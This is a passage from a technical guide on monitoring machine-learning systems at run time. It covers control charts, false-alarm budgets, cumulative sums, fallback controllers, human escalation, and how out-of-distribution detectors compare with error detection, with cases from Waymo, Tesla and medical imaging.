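Separate limits on two quantities accept any pair of values inside a rectangle. Suppose the conveyor camera's exposure time varies. Short exposures give dark, sharp images, and long ones give bright images with some motion blur. Mean brightness averages 120 with a standard deviation of 15, and sharpness, corrected for brightness, averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their correlation is −0.8. Limits at three standard deviations accept any image with brightness from 75 to 165 and sharpness from 0.7 to 1.3.

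An image with a brightness of 90 and a sharpness of 0.8 passes both rules. It is both fairly dark and fairly blurred, a combination this camera hardly ever produces. The training data probably contain no such images, and an engineer who tested darkness and blur separately has not tested the model on images with both.

Hotelling's T² measures how unusual a combination is. If z₁ and z₂ are the two distances from the mean in standard deviations, and r is their correlation, then

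T² = (z₁² − 2r · z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

The dark, blurred image has z₁ = z₂ = −2, so T² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) / 0.36 = 40. An equally dark image with a sharpness of 1.2 has a T² of 4.4. If the two quantities follow a normal distribution, 1% of ordinary images have a T² above 9.2. Images below that limit fall inside a tilted ellipse, which excludes two corners of the rectangle.

*Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, from a textbook on quality control, gives an example with 20 groups of measurements of two properties whose correlation is about 0.92. Separate limits on each property raise no alarm, but two of the groups fall outside the ellipse that sets a joint limit on both.

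An alarm from T² doesn't show which quantity caused it or whether the model fails on the image. An engineer can instead use a rule that is easier to read to reject images in the untested corner. The darkness score is (120 − brightness) / 45 and the blur score is (1.0 − sharpness) / 0.3, with negative scores counted as zero. Each score reaches 1 at the limit of the rectangle. The rule rejects an image if its scores add up to more than 1, so it rejects the dark, blurred image (0.67 + 0.67 = 1.33) and accepts the dark, sharp one (0.67). Tests on images with both faults would show whether 1 is the right limit.

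### False alarms add up

If ten independent rules each flag 1% of normal inputs, together they flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each rule may flag only about 0.1%. Rules that tend to trigger on the same inputs produce fewer false alarms in total. The total never exceeds the sum of the separate rates, so ten rules at 0.1% stay within 1% even if they are not independent.

Such strict limits need a lot of data. In the method that Magesh and colleagues use, the monitor compares a new image's score with the scores of n ordinary images and calculates

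p = (1 + number of ordinary images with a score at least as extreme) / (1 + n)

The smallest possible p is 1/(1 + n), so a rule that triggers at 0.1% needs at least 999 ordinary images.

Splitting the allowance equally also ignores weak evidence from several rules. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and relaxes the limit at each step. With ten rules and a total of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm if one p-value is at most 0.1%, two are at most 0.2%, or five are at most 0.5%. Magesh and colleagues adapted the procedure to scores that depend on one another, which requires stricter limits. Their version can guarantee the false-alarm rate but not the recall, because nobody knows in advance what all the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

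Requiring two rules to agree cuts false alarms much more. Suppose 1% of inputs are bad and a rule has 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 inputs, the rule raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its alarms are correct. The table shows the effect of adding a second, independent rule with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

| Alarm if | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
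|---|---|---|---|
| The single rule triggers | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| Either of two rules triggers | 99.8% | 9.8% | 9% |
| Both rules trigger | 90% | 0.25% | 78% |

The gain in precision from requiring two rules to agree depends on how independent their false alarms are. Two sharpness rules that both react to fog will often be wrong together, and if they always trigger on the same images, precision stays at 16%. Requiring agreement also makes no sense for rules that detect different faults, since a frozen camera's images need not be dark.

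Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem with video. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 108 false alarms an hour.

### Waiting for several frames

A persistence filter raises an alarm only after several consecutive frames break a rule. If the 108 false alarms were independent, a three-frame filter would raise a false alarm about once every 9,000 hours, because the chance of three false alarms in a row is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

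Consecutive frames from one camera are strongly correlated. A reflection that breaks a rule in one frame will probably still be there a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose that after wrongly flagging one frame, the rule has a 90% chance of flagging the next. The 108 wrongly flagged frames per hour then form about 11 runs, with an average length of ten frames. Since 81% of the runs last at least three frames, a filter that requires three flagged frames in a row still raises about nine false alarms an hour. Requiring 30 in a row lowers this to about one every two hours, but delays every alarm by a second.

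The filter also hides real failures that are shorter than its window. It suits a brightness rule, but it would stop a rule against an object vanishing for a single frame from ever raising an alarm. During a longer failure, a single frame that passes the rule can reset the count. An engineer can prevent this by raising the alarm when, for example, eight of the last ten frames break the rule.

Using separate thresholds to start and end an alarm reduces repeated alarms when a value hovers around a limit. Suppose successive images have a brightness of 61, 59, 61, 58, 62, 59, 66 and 71. With a single limit of 60, the monitor raises three alarms. If the alarm starts below 60 and ends only above 70, the monitor raises one, which lasts from the second image until the last. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the usual noise, but a wide gap keeps the alarm on after conditions have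 recovered.

### Cumulative sums

A persistence filter ignores readings that stay just inside the limit, however many there are. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small deviations until they amount to strong evidence. For an upward shift, the monitor computes

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

where yᵢ is the reading's distance from the normal mean in standard deviations. It raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes C fall back towards zero while readings are normal, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect.

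*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, works through an example with a normal mean of 50, a standard deviation of 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. After the seventh reading, the mean rises to about 56.5.

| Reading | Value | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
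| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change. A plain limit at three standard deviations would be 65, and none of these readings comes close to it.

The textbook also compares the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Plain limit | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
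| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster than a plain limit, but large ones slightly more slowly. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023, *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*) therefore recommend using a plain limit alongside a cumulative sum or a similar weighted average. They prefer the plain limit for brief disturbances.

These settings come from industrial quality control, where readings may be minutes or hours apart. At 30 frames a second, 465 readings take 15.5 seconds, so a video monitor needs a much higher h.

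The figures also assume independent readings. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T2 Control Chart* (Vanhatalo and Kulahci, 2014) notes that frequent sampling makes successive readings depend on one another, which changes the false-alarm rate and the ability to detect shifts. If one random disturbance raises the readings for twenty frames in a row, the cumulative sum adds it twenty times. Averaging the frames in each second reduces this effect, but Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that too much averaging loses information.

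*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) tests a cumulative sum on video from a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A learned detector scores how unusual each frame is. To avoid the dependence between frames, the detector generates several variants of the current frame and scores those. In 92 of 200 runs, simulated rain became heavier than in the training data, and the monitor detected the change in all 92. With the alarm threshold h at 42, it raised false alarms in 2 of the other 108 runs and took 17.9 frames on average to detect the rain. Raising h to 49 removed both false alarms and increased the average delay to 19.8 frames.

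At 20 frames a second, 19.8 frames take almost a second, and a car travelling at 95 kilometres an hour covers 26 metres in that time. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the test was short. One typical run lasted seven seconds, and at that length the 108 runs amount to about 13 minutes of driving. Even a monitor that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would have a 5% chance of raising none in 13 minutes.

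### Logging, rejecting and measuring again

Logging is the mildest response to an alarm. It doesn't change how the system operates, so a system can log 108 false alarms an hour without harm if software sorts them before anyone has to read them. It also provides no protection when the alarm occurs.

Rejecting an input works well when another will soon follow. A video system that discards one frame in a thousand loses little, but a weld inspection system may have only one photograph from each angle, so a rejection creates work for an operator.

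A system can also repeat the measurement. If a photograph is blurred by motion, a second one may be sharp. Repeating helps only if the cause has gone. A camera with mud on its lens will keep taking bad pictures, so the system needs a limit on the number of attempts and another response after that.

### Switching to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance combines a monitor with a fallback. An early form, the Simplex architecture, pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can verify. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's main controller is complex, and a secondary controller based on the older 747 keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

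The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. If an aircraft is drifting towards the edge of a taxiway, the alarm has to come while the aircraft can still brake to a stop on the taxiway. Persistence filters and cumulative sums delay the alarm, so the engineer has to subtract their delay from the time available.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes such a design for an aircraft that steers itself on the ground. A neural network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline by conventional methods:

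- One uses satellite positioning, and the system prefers it when it is available.
- One detects the painted line with ordinary image processing. It takes over when satellite positioning is unavailable or has the larger error.
- One adds up accelerations from inertial sensors, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it when the other two are unavailable.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and its output helps determine when the system returns to normal operation after an alarm.

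A component called the contingency manager then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Halving the speed cuts the stopping distance to a quarter, given the same braking force. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reduce their uncertainty, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway. Cofer's team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects the monitor and the command, along with a proof that the software follows those specifications.

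Collins Aerospace, which led the project, ran the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This shows that the design can work, but neither source gives a false-alarm rate, so we don't know how often it would stop an aircraft needlessly.

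Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because satellite positioning gives the aircraft's location without a camera, but they have no such shortcut for recognising a pedestrian. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) nevertheless describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced control systems. One of its examples of success, software that takes over from a pilot to avoid hitting the ground, contains no machine learning.

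A gradual response can also work with a single monitor. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a simulated aircraft slows slightly each time the monitor detects a failure. It resumes normal control when a safe image arrives and stops if the failures continue. The checks reduced the control rate from 33 to 25 updates per second.

### Asking a person

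A person can resolve cases that no rule covers, but only if requests arrive slowly enough. Suppose ten remote operators each need 20 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,800 an hour. If 500 cars each send two requests an hour, the operators can answer all 1,000. If something makes every car send ten an hour, 5,000 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 3,200 every hour. Frequent false alarms also make people less attentive.

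Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut disrupted the mobile networks that remote operators depend on.

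Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It then began to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. An engineer who plans for the average number of requests will not be prepared for a single cause that triggers the same rule in every vehicle at once.

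### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping can be dangerous, even though it seems the safest response. A stationary aircraft may be in the path of one that is landing, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. During the San Francisco power cut, some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. In an earthquake or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could be a serious hazard.

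Many fallback designs consider only the vehicle's immediate safety. For example, a car could stop in a way that satisfies every collision rule but blocks the entrance to a fire station. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes earlier work as focused on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Its framework instead checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to finish its mission.

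The harm from stopping determines how reliable an alarm must be. Let p be the monitor's precision, H the harm from continuing through a real failure, and S the harm from stopping. If stopping always prevents H, it is worthwhile when

p · H > S

With a precision of 16%, stopping is worthwhile only if the harm from a failure, H, is more than six times the harm from a stop, S. In an empty car park, S is close to zero, so even a poor monitor can justify a stop. On a motorway, S may be nearly as large as H, so the car should stop only if the alarm is almost certainly right, and otherwise slow down or leave the road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) reports that, in a simulator, more than 80% of the runs in which its monitor made a taxiing aircraft brake to a halt would otherwise have ended in failure. Stopping was therefore worthwhile if H was at least 1.25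 times S.

Engineers can set a threshold by first deciding how often the response it triggers may happen unnecessarily. Suppose an operator accepts one false stop in ten hours of driving. At 30 frames a second, that allows one false stop in 1.08 million frames, after any persistence filter. If ten rules can each stop the car and share this allowance equally, each may cause one false stop in about 11 million frames. To show with 95% confidence that the whole monitor meets the target, the engineers would need about 30 hours of ordinary driving without a false stop.

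## Failures the rules miss and how learned detectors compare

Rules miss some failures because a limit is too loose. If a model fails on images with a mean brightness below 62 but the monitor alarms only below 50, an image at 55 raises no alarm. An engineer can fix this by raising the limit. Other failures don't affect anything the rules measure, so no limit would catch them.

### Five kinds of miss

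Engineers write rules only for faults they have thought of. In digital X-ray files, for example, high pixel values can mean either bright or dark, and a header field records which. If a software update makes a hospital's system ignore that field, some X-rays reach the model as negatives. In the 4 × 4 grid that illustrated the image formulas, a row of 50, 50, 200, 200 becomes 205, 205, 55, 55. The mean brightness moves only from 125 to 130, while the contrast stays at 75 and the sharpness at 22,500. An engineer who knew about the problem could easily write a rule for it.

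A sharp, well-lit photograph can also show a kind of object absent from the model's training data. Suppose a classifier trained on 43 kinds of German traffic sign receives a photograph of a Belgian sign with no German counterpart. It can only output one of its 43 classes. The photograph passes every quality rule, and the output passes any rule that checks for a valid class.

A model's predictions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Suppose a bearing has 400 hours left and a model predicts 500. The model then predicts 490 after ten hours of use and 480 after twenty. The estimate plus the hours run stays at 500, so the rule that limits jumps in this sum never triggers. When the bearing fails, the model still predicts 100 more hours.

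An attacker can change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. If no pixel changes by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, neither the mean brightness nor the contrast can change by more than 8, and most validity ranges are much wider than that. The weakest CIFAR-10 classifier that Gupta and colleagues tested failed on every image altered within this limit.

Finally, one fault can affect both the monitor and the model. Suppose two pressure sensors send their signals through the same converter, which starts to report every value 3% too low. The two readings still match, so the neighbour rule raises no alarm, and the model makes its forecast from wrong data. A third sensor with its own converter would reveal the fault, but another rule on the same two signals probably would not.

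### Correct alarms and missed errors

Checking a sample of alarms gives a monitor's precision but provides no information about errors that raised no alarm. Suppose a model processes 100,000 images and its monitor raises 2,000 alarms. Engineers check 500 of the alarms and find that 400 are correct, so the precision is 80% and the monitor caught about 1,600 errors. The recall depends on the other 98,000 images:

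| Error rate among images without an alarm | Errors missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98 | 94% |
| 1% | 980 | 62% |
| 5% | 4,900 | 25% |

Precision is 80% in every row, so the high precision that Kang and colleagues measured for their model assertions is compatible with any of these recalls.

Coverage is the share of failures, or of failure types, that the rules can detect at all. It differs from recall because recall also depends on the limits. A brightness rule covers dark images even if a loose limit makes it miss half of them, but it doesn't cover the Belgian sign at any limit. If the rules cover 70% of a model's failures, tightening the limits can't raise recall above 70%, except through alarms that happen to coincide with other failures.

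### Estimating coverage

Engineers can inject faults into test data and count how many of the resulting errors raise an alarm. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) adapted this method from tests of dependable computer systems. They built 79 test sets from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects. The sets contain new classes, noise, changed conditions such as snow, crafted inputs, and images corrupted beyond recognition. For each image, the researchers recorded separately whether the monitor flagged it as unfamiliar and whether the alarm stopped a wrong answer.

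Injected faults can only represent failures that someone has thought of, and often the same people wrote the rules. Fault injection also doesn't show how common each fault is in use. A set of rules that detects four of five injected fault types covers 80% of the tested types, but if the fifth type causes 60% of the failures in use, the rules detect at most 40% of them.

The injected faults may also be unrealistic. In one test in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) altered a random part of a scan by blurring it, adding noise or changing its contrast. A detector trained on similar artificial damage did best, but they concluded that such success has no clinical value because no medical scanner produces such damage.

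Labelling a random sample of inputs avoids having to guess which faults will occur. In the example with 100,000 images, engineers could label 2,000 of the images that raised no alarm. If the model was wrong on 20 of them, the error rate is 1% and the estimated recall is 62%. This estimate is imprecise because it relies on only 20 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, which puts the recall between roughly 51% and 73%, even if the number of errors caught is exact.

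A sample of this size will almost certainly contain no example of a failure that occurs once in a million images, and a sample collected in July will have no images of snow. Labellers also can't see what the camera didn't capture. If glare completely hides a pedestrian, the labeller may mark the road as empty, as the model did.

Incident records contain failures that nobody injected and that a random sample would probably miss. But most errors cause no incident, and organisations differ in how well they record the ones that do. An investigation of Tesla's driver assistance shows both problems.

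### The investigation of Tesla's visibility detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to perceive the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began phasing out radar and introduced what the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

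NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, in which one person died and one was injured. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system either did not detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency was also examining whether six more crashes were connected, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which cites Reuters.

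On 18 March 2026, NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis to assess whether the system can detect degraded visibility and warn the driver in time. Electrek (2026) reports that the analysis covers roughly 3.2 million vehicles and is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. According to Tesla, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Three in nine is a very rough estimate of coverage, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 70%, and the affected crashes might still have happened. The nine crashes are also not an independent test, because Tesla made updates in response to known crashes.

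Crash records can't be used to calculate the detector's recall because they largely omit cases where a warning came in time for the driver to avoid a collision. They also omit near misses. NHTSA reports that gaps in Tesla's internal data and labels prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes and may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, requests the monthly mileage in each driving mode because investigators need to compare crashes with how far the cars drove with FSD on.

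The public documents don't show whether the detector uses hand-written rules. In the July letter, NHTSA requests the sizes of the training and test sets for two versions of the detector, their classification cut-offs, and their counts of correct and false detections. These requests suggest that at least part of the detector is learned. NHTSA also requests a description of the software's logic, which could include rules. The case is therefore evidence about how hard it is to detect poor visibility and warn drivers in time, not about the merits of hand-written rules.

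Several of NHTSA's questions could be asked of any monitor. The agency asks which visibility conditions the system can't recognise, and how much time passes between the first appearance of an obstruction, its detection and the alert. It also asks whether changes that reduced false braking caused more missed detections. Another question is about a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which may lead a driver to miss the alert even if the detector works.

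Tesla had to answer most of the questions by 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 September to answer the one about false braking. News coverage up to early December mentions neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Even an ideal detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some of a model's errors, so Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs the model gets right. In their view, a monitor should reject inputs outside that scope, even if they resemble the training data, and accept inputs inside it, even if they are unfamiliar.

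A system becomes less available when its monitor rejects a right answer on an unfamiliar input, and less safe when the monitor accepts a wrong answer on a familiar one. The right set of alarms also depends on the model, because two classifiers trained on the same photographs make different mistakes even though the same inputs are familiar to both.

Guérin and colleagues also consider error detection easier to define, since anyone can check a model's answer against a label, whereas people disagree about which inputs count as unfamiliar.

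To test how much the difference matters, they paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained crafted inputs. Using two networks for each pairing gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar", and counted the classifier errors it would have caught.

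For new classes, the perfect OOD detector's median recall was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of these scenarios. Recall was lower still for degraded images and crafted inputs. Precision was 1 for new classes because the classifier's predictions were always wrong on classes it had never learned. Precision was considerably lower for degraded images and crafted inputs because the classifier still labeled many of them correctly.

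The figure of 7% may understate the problem in ordinary use, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Take a classifier that is right on 93.7% of familiar images and always wrong on new classes. If half of the images show new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches 14%, because most errors now occur on familiar images:

| Per 10,000 images | Errors on new classes | Errors on familiar images | Recall of a perfect OOD detector |
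|---|---|---|---|
| Half show new classes | 5,000 | 315 | 94% |
| 1% show new classes | 100 | 624 | 14% |

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in all 54 scenarios. The monitors ranked differently for OOD detection than for error detection. A monitor called Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs. An engineer who chose a monitor from published OOD scores could therefore choose the wrong one for detecting errors.

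Monitors often learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the model gets wrong. In their last experiment, Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified images, and the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but it requires no new data. An engineer whose hand-written rule sets a brightness limit at a percentile of the training images could leave out the misclassified ones too.

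### The case for rejecting a right answer

A model can be right by luck. Suppose a weld classifier receives a black photograph and answers "compliant". Nearly all welds are good, so the answer is nearly always right. When it is, an evaluator who counts only the classifier's errors would record the brightness rule's alarm as false. But the alarm is justified because the photograph contains no information about the weld, and a factory that accepted such answers would pass every bad weld whose photograph was black.

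Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) argue more generally for OOD detection in *Monitizer*. They consider a network's answer on an unfamiliar input unreliable, however confident the network is, because nobody knows how it behaves on such data. Labelled tests partly support this view, since the error rate they establish may not hold in conditions they don't include. Even if the runway detector finds the runway in a few foggy images, the engineers have no reliable error rate for fog.

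Some unfamiliar inputs don't need to be rejected. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested detectors for a network that outlines tumours in brain scans, and counted scans of healthy people as unfamiliar. Such networks often correctly outline nothing in a healthy scan, yet a detector scores higher on their benchmark if it rejects the scan. They themselves question whether the absence of a tumour should count as abnormal.

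An engineer can resolve much of the disagreement by counting errors and unfamiliar inputs separately. Error detection should determine when the system stops or discards an answer, since both responses are wasteful when the answer was right. The system can log unfamiliar inputs on which the model seems to work. If the log fills with foggy images, engineers can label them, measure the error rate in fog, and then decide whether to extend the operational design domain. The system should reject a completely black image even without such a test.

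Guérin and colleagues do not reject unfamiliar test data either. They recommend including it in tests of error detection, which researchers rarely do.

### Learned detectors on different kinds of data

The performance of learned detectors varies greatly with the kind of unfamiliar data. Azeem and colleagues used their software, Monitizer, to compare 19 monitors. In one test, they trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and gave the monitors altered digits and Japanese characters. The table shows four of the monitors' AUROC scores, for which 0.5 is chance.

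| Unfamiliar data | GradNorm | Mahalanobis | Energy | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Digits with higher contrast | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Inverted digits | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

GradNorm was the best of the 19 monitors on noise but scored zero on inverted digits, meaning it rated every inverted digit as more normal than every ordinary one. An engineer who tested it only on noise would have had no reason to expect this failure.

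The ranking of the monitors should be treated with some caution because the scores for Energy and MaxLogit add up to 1 in every row. Both monitors use the network's raw class scores and usually give similar results, so one of them probably has the wrong sign in the software or in the evaluation. Correcting a sign would still leave uneven results. For example, GradNorm with its sign reversed would score 1.00 on inverted digits and 0.11 on noise.

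A brightness rule with a limit of 127 would perfectly separate the inverted digits from the originals. MNIST digits are white on black, and inversion raises their mean brightness from about 33 to about 222 out of 255. The rule is useless for rotated digits and Japanese characters, which are also white on black. It would also miss inversion in an image with similar light and dark areas, such as the 4 × 4 grid, because the mean would barely change.

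Tuning a detector for one kind of data can make it perform worse on other data. Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors to recognise colour photographs as unfamiliar while accepting at least 70% of ordinary digits. The monitor that models the network's internal activity with normal distributions detected the photographs best but accepted only about 70% of the digits. The other three accepted more digits but detected fewer photographs. They also report that tuning for one kind of unfamiliar data affects performance on other kinds.

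Ferreira and colleagues found similar contrasts in their 2021 benchmark, which scored monitors by the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for guessing and −1 for one that is always wrong). A monitor that tries to rebuild each image scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow but −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. On crafted versions of everyday photographs, all three learned monitors scored between −0.23 and 0.06.

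The three monitors also lowered performance on ordinary images. On traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone but between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its answers. In one timing example, each monitor took at least 25 times as long as the classifier.

These results are not a fair measure of all learned detectors. Ferreira and colleagues used a small network of an old type and monitors published by 2020. They had to choose some alarm limits themselves because the original papers gave none. They also did not run hand-written rules on the same images.

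### Intensity histograms on 3D medical scans

On some data, very simple measurements can rival large networks. Vasiliuk and colleagues tested this on three-dimensional scans with a method that uses only a histogram, a count of how many points in a scan have each level of brightness. The method works in four steps:

1. Bring all scans to the same resolution and scale of brightness.
2. Count the points in each brightness interval, which turns a scan into a list of numbers.
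3. Shorten the list with principal component analysis, keeping nearly all the variation among training scans.
4. Measure the distance from the new scan's list to the nearest training scan's list. A large distance means that the scan is unfamiliar.

They compared it with six other detectors on 13 kinds of unfamiliar scan. For each detector, they set the limit so that 95% of ordinary scans passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar scans that also passed. Lower figures are better, and random guessing would give 95%.

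| Unfamiliar scans | Histogram | Network's internal features | Network trained on artificial damage | Disagreement of five networks | Limits on outlined volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT: head instead of chest | 0% | 0% | 12% | 51% | 53% |
| CT: abdomen instead of chest | 51% | 13% | 56% | 93% | 84% |
| CT: different scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| CT: average of six kinds | 43% | 42% | 36% | 68% | 79% |
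| MRI: different scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% | 66% | 74% |
| MRI: different type of tumour | 0% | 0% | 10% | 81% | 1% |
| MRI: patient moved | 0% | 58% | 73% | 88% | 94% |
| MRI: average of seven kinds | 8% | 21% | 41% | 81% | 60% |

On MRI, the histogram was better on average than every deep detector, but on CT the network trained on artificial damage had the best average. A likely reason is that CT values follow a fixed physical scale, so two scanners give the same tissue similar values. MRI has no such scale, and a new scanner often changes the whole histogram.

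The histogram method learns from the training scans what is normal, so it is not a hand-written rule. The check in the outlined-volume column is closer to one. It raises an alarm if the total volume outlined by the tumour or nodule network is unusually small or large. Both limits were set from ordinary scans, but an engineer could set them from medical knowledge instead. The check caught 99% of the scans with a different type of tumour, but only 6% of those with simulated patient movement. On MRI, outlined volume still did better on average than the disagreement among five networks.

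The histogram also contains no information about position. A mirrored scan has the same histogram as the original, so the method can't detect a fault that swaps left and right.

Vasiliuk and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the histogram method, so the benchmark could have favoured their method. The method has some independent support, as an early version came second in its track of an open competition for detectors of unfamiliar medical scans, according to *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022). Both evaluations tested whether detectors recognised unfamiliar scans, not whether they caught the scans that the segmentation network outlined badly.

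### What a learned detector adds to a set of rules

Simple measures have an advantage when the ordinary data are very uniform. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) examines whether medical imaging needs deep detectors, since hospitals take most images with dedicated devices under standard conditions. In one of its examples, software for photographs of the retina receives a chest X-ray or a picture of the outside of the eye. A colour rule could easily reject the X-ray, because it is grey and most retinal photographs are orange or red, but the rule might accept the picture of the outside of the eye.

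In results from 2025 and 2026, learned methods did better on Drenkow and Unberath's varied photographs and on a large time-series benchmark, but simple quality features helped on Sulman and colleagues' degraded photographs of the retina.

A learned detector is most likely to help with unknown objects and unforeseen faults, because no one has to describe them in advance. It is less suited to catching a consistent wrong answer on a familiar input, because the input looks normal to any detector of unfamiliar data. Learned detectors performed poorly on crafted inputs in Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark. A fault in a shared camera can mislead a learned detector as easily as a rule.

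A detector's score on its own doesn't show how much it would add to an existing set of rules. Suppose a model made 100 errors in a labelled test, and the rules caught 60. The engineer can choose between two detectors with the same false-alarm rate:

| | Errors caught | Already caught by the rules | New errors caught | Total with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 70 | 55 | 15 | 75 |
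| Detector B | 40 | 10 | 30 | 90 |

Detector B is the better addition to the rules, even though detector A is better on its own. The engineer should also compare how many new false alarms each detector adds, because one whose false alarms mostly coincide with those of the rules creates less extra work.

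## Keeping rules valid as data, sensors and models change

A rule that was correct when an engineer wrote it can become wrong without anyone editing it, because its limits hold only for a particular sensor, model and place. When one of these changes, the rule may raise false alarms or miss faults it used to catch. People soon notice false alarms, but missed faults are harder to notice because the rule also raises no alarm when nothing is wrong.

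### What makes a correct rule wrong

Software updates can change a signal without making it look broken. Suppose an update makes a tank's pressure sensor report absolute pressure instead of pressure above the atmosphere. Every reading rises by about 1 bar, so 6.2 bar becomes 7.2 bar. That is still within the instrument's range, so the range rule raises no alarm. But a 10-bar limit now triggers when the tank is at about 9 bar on the old scale.

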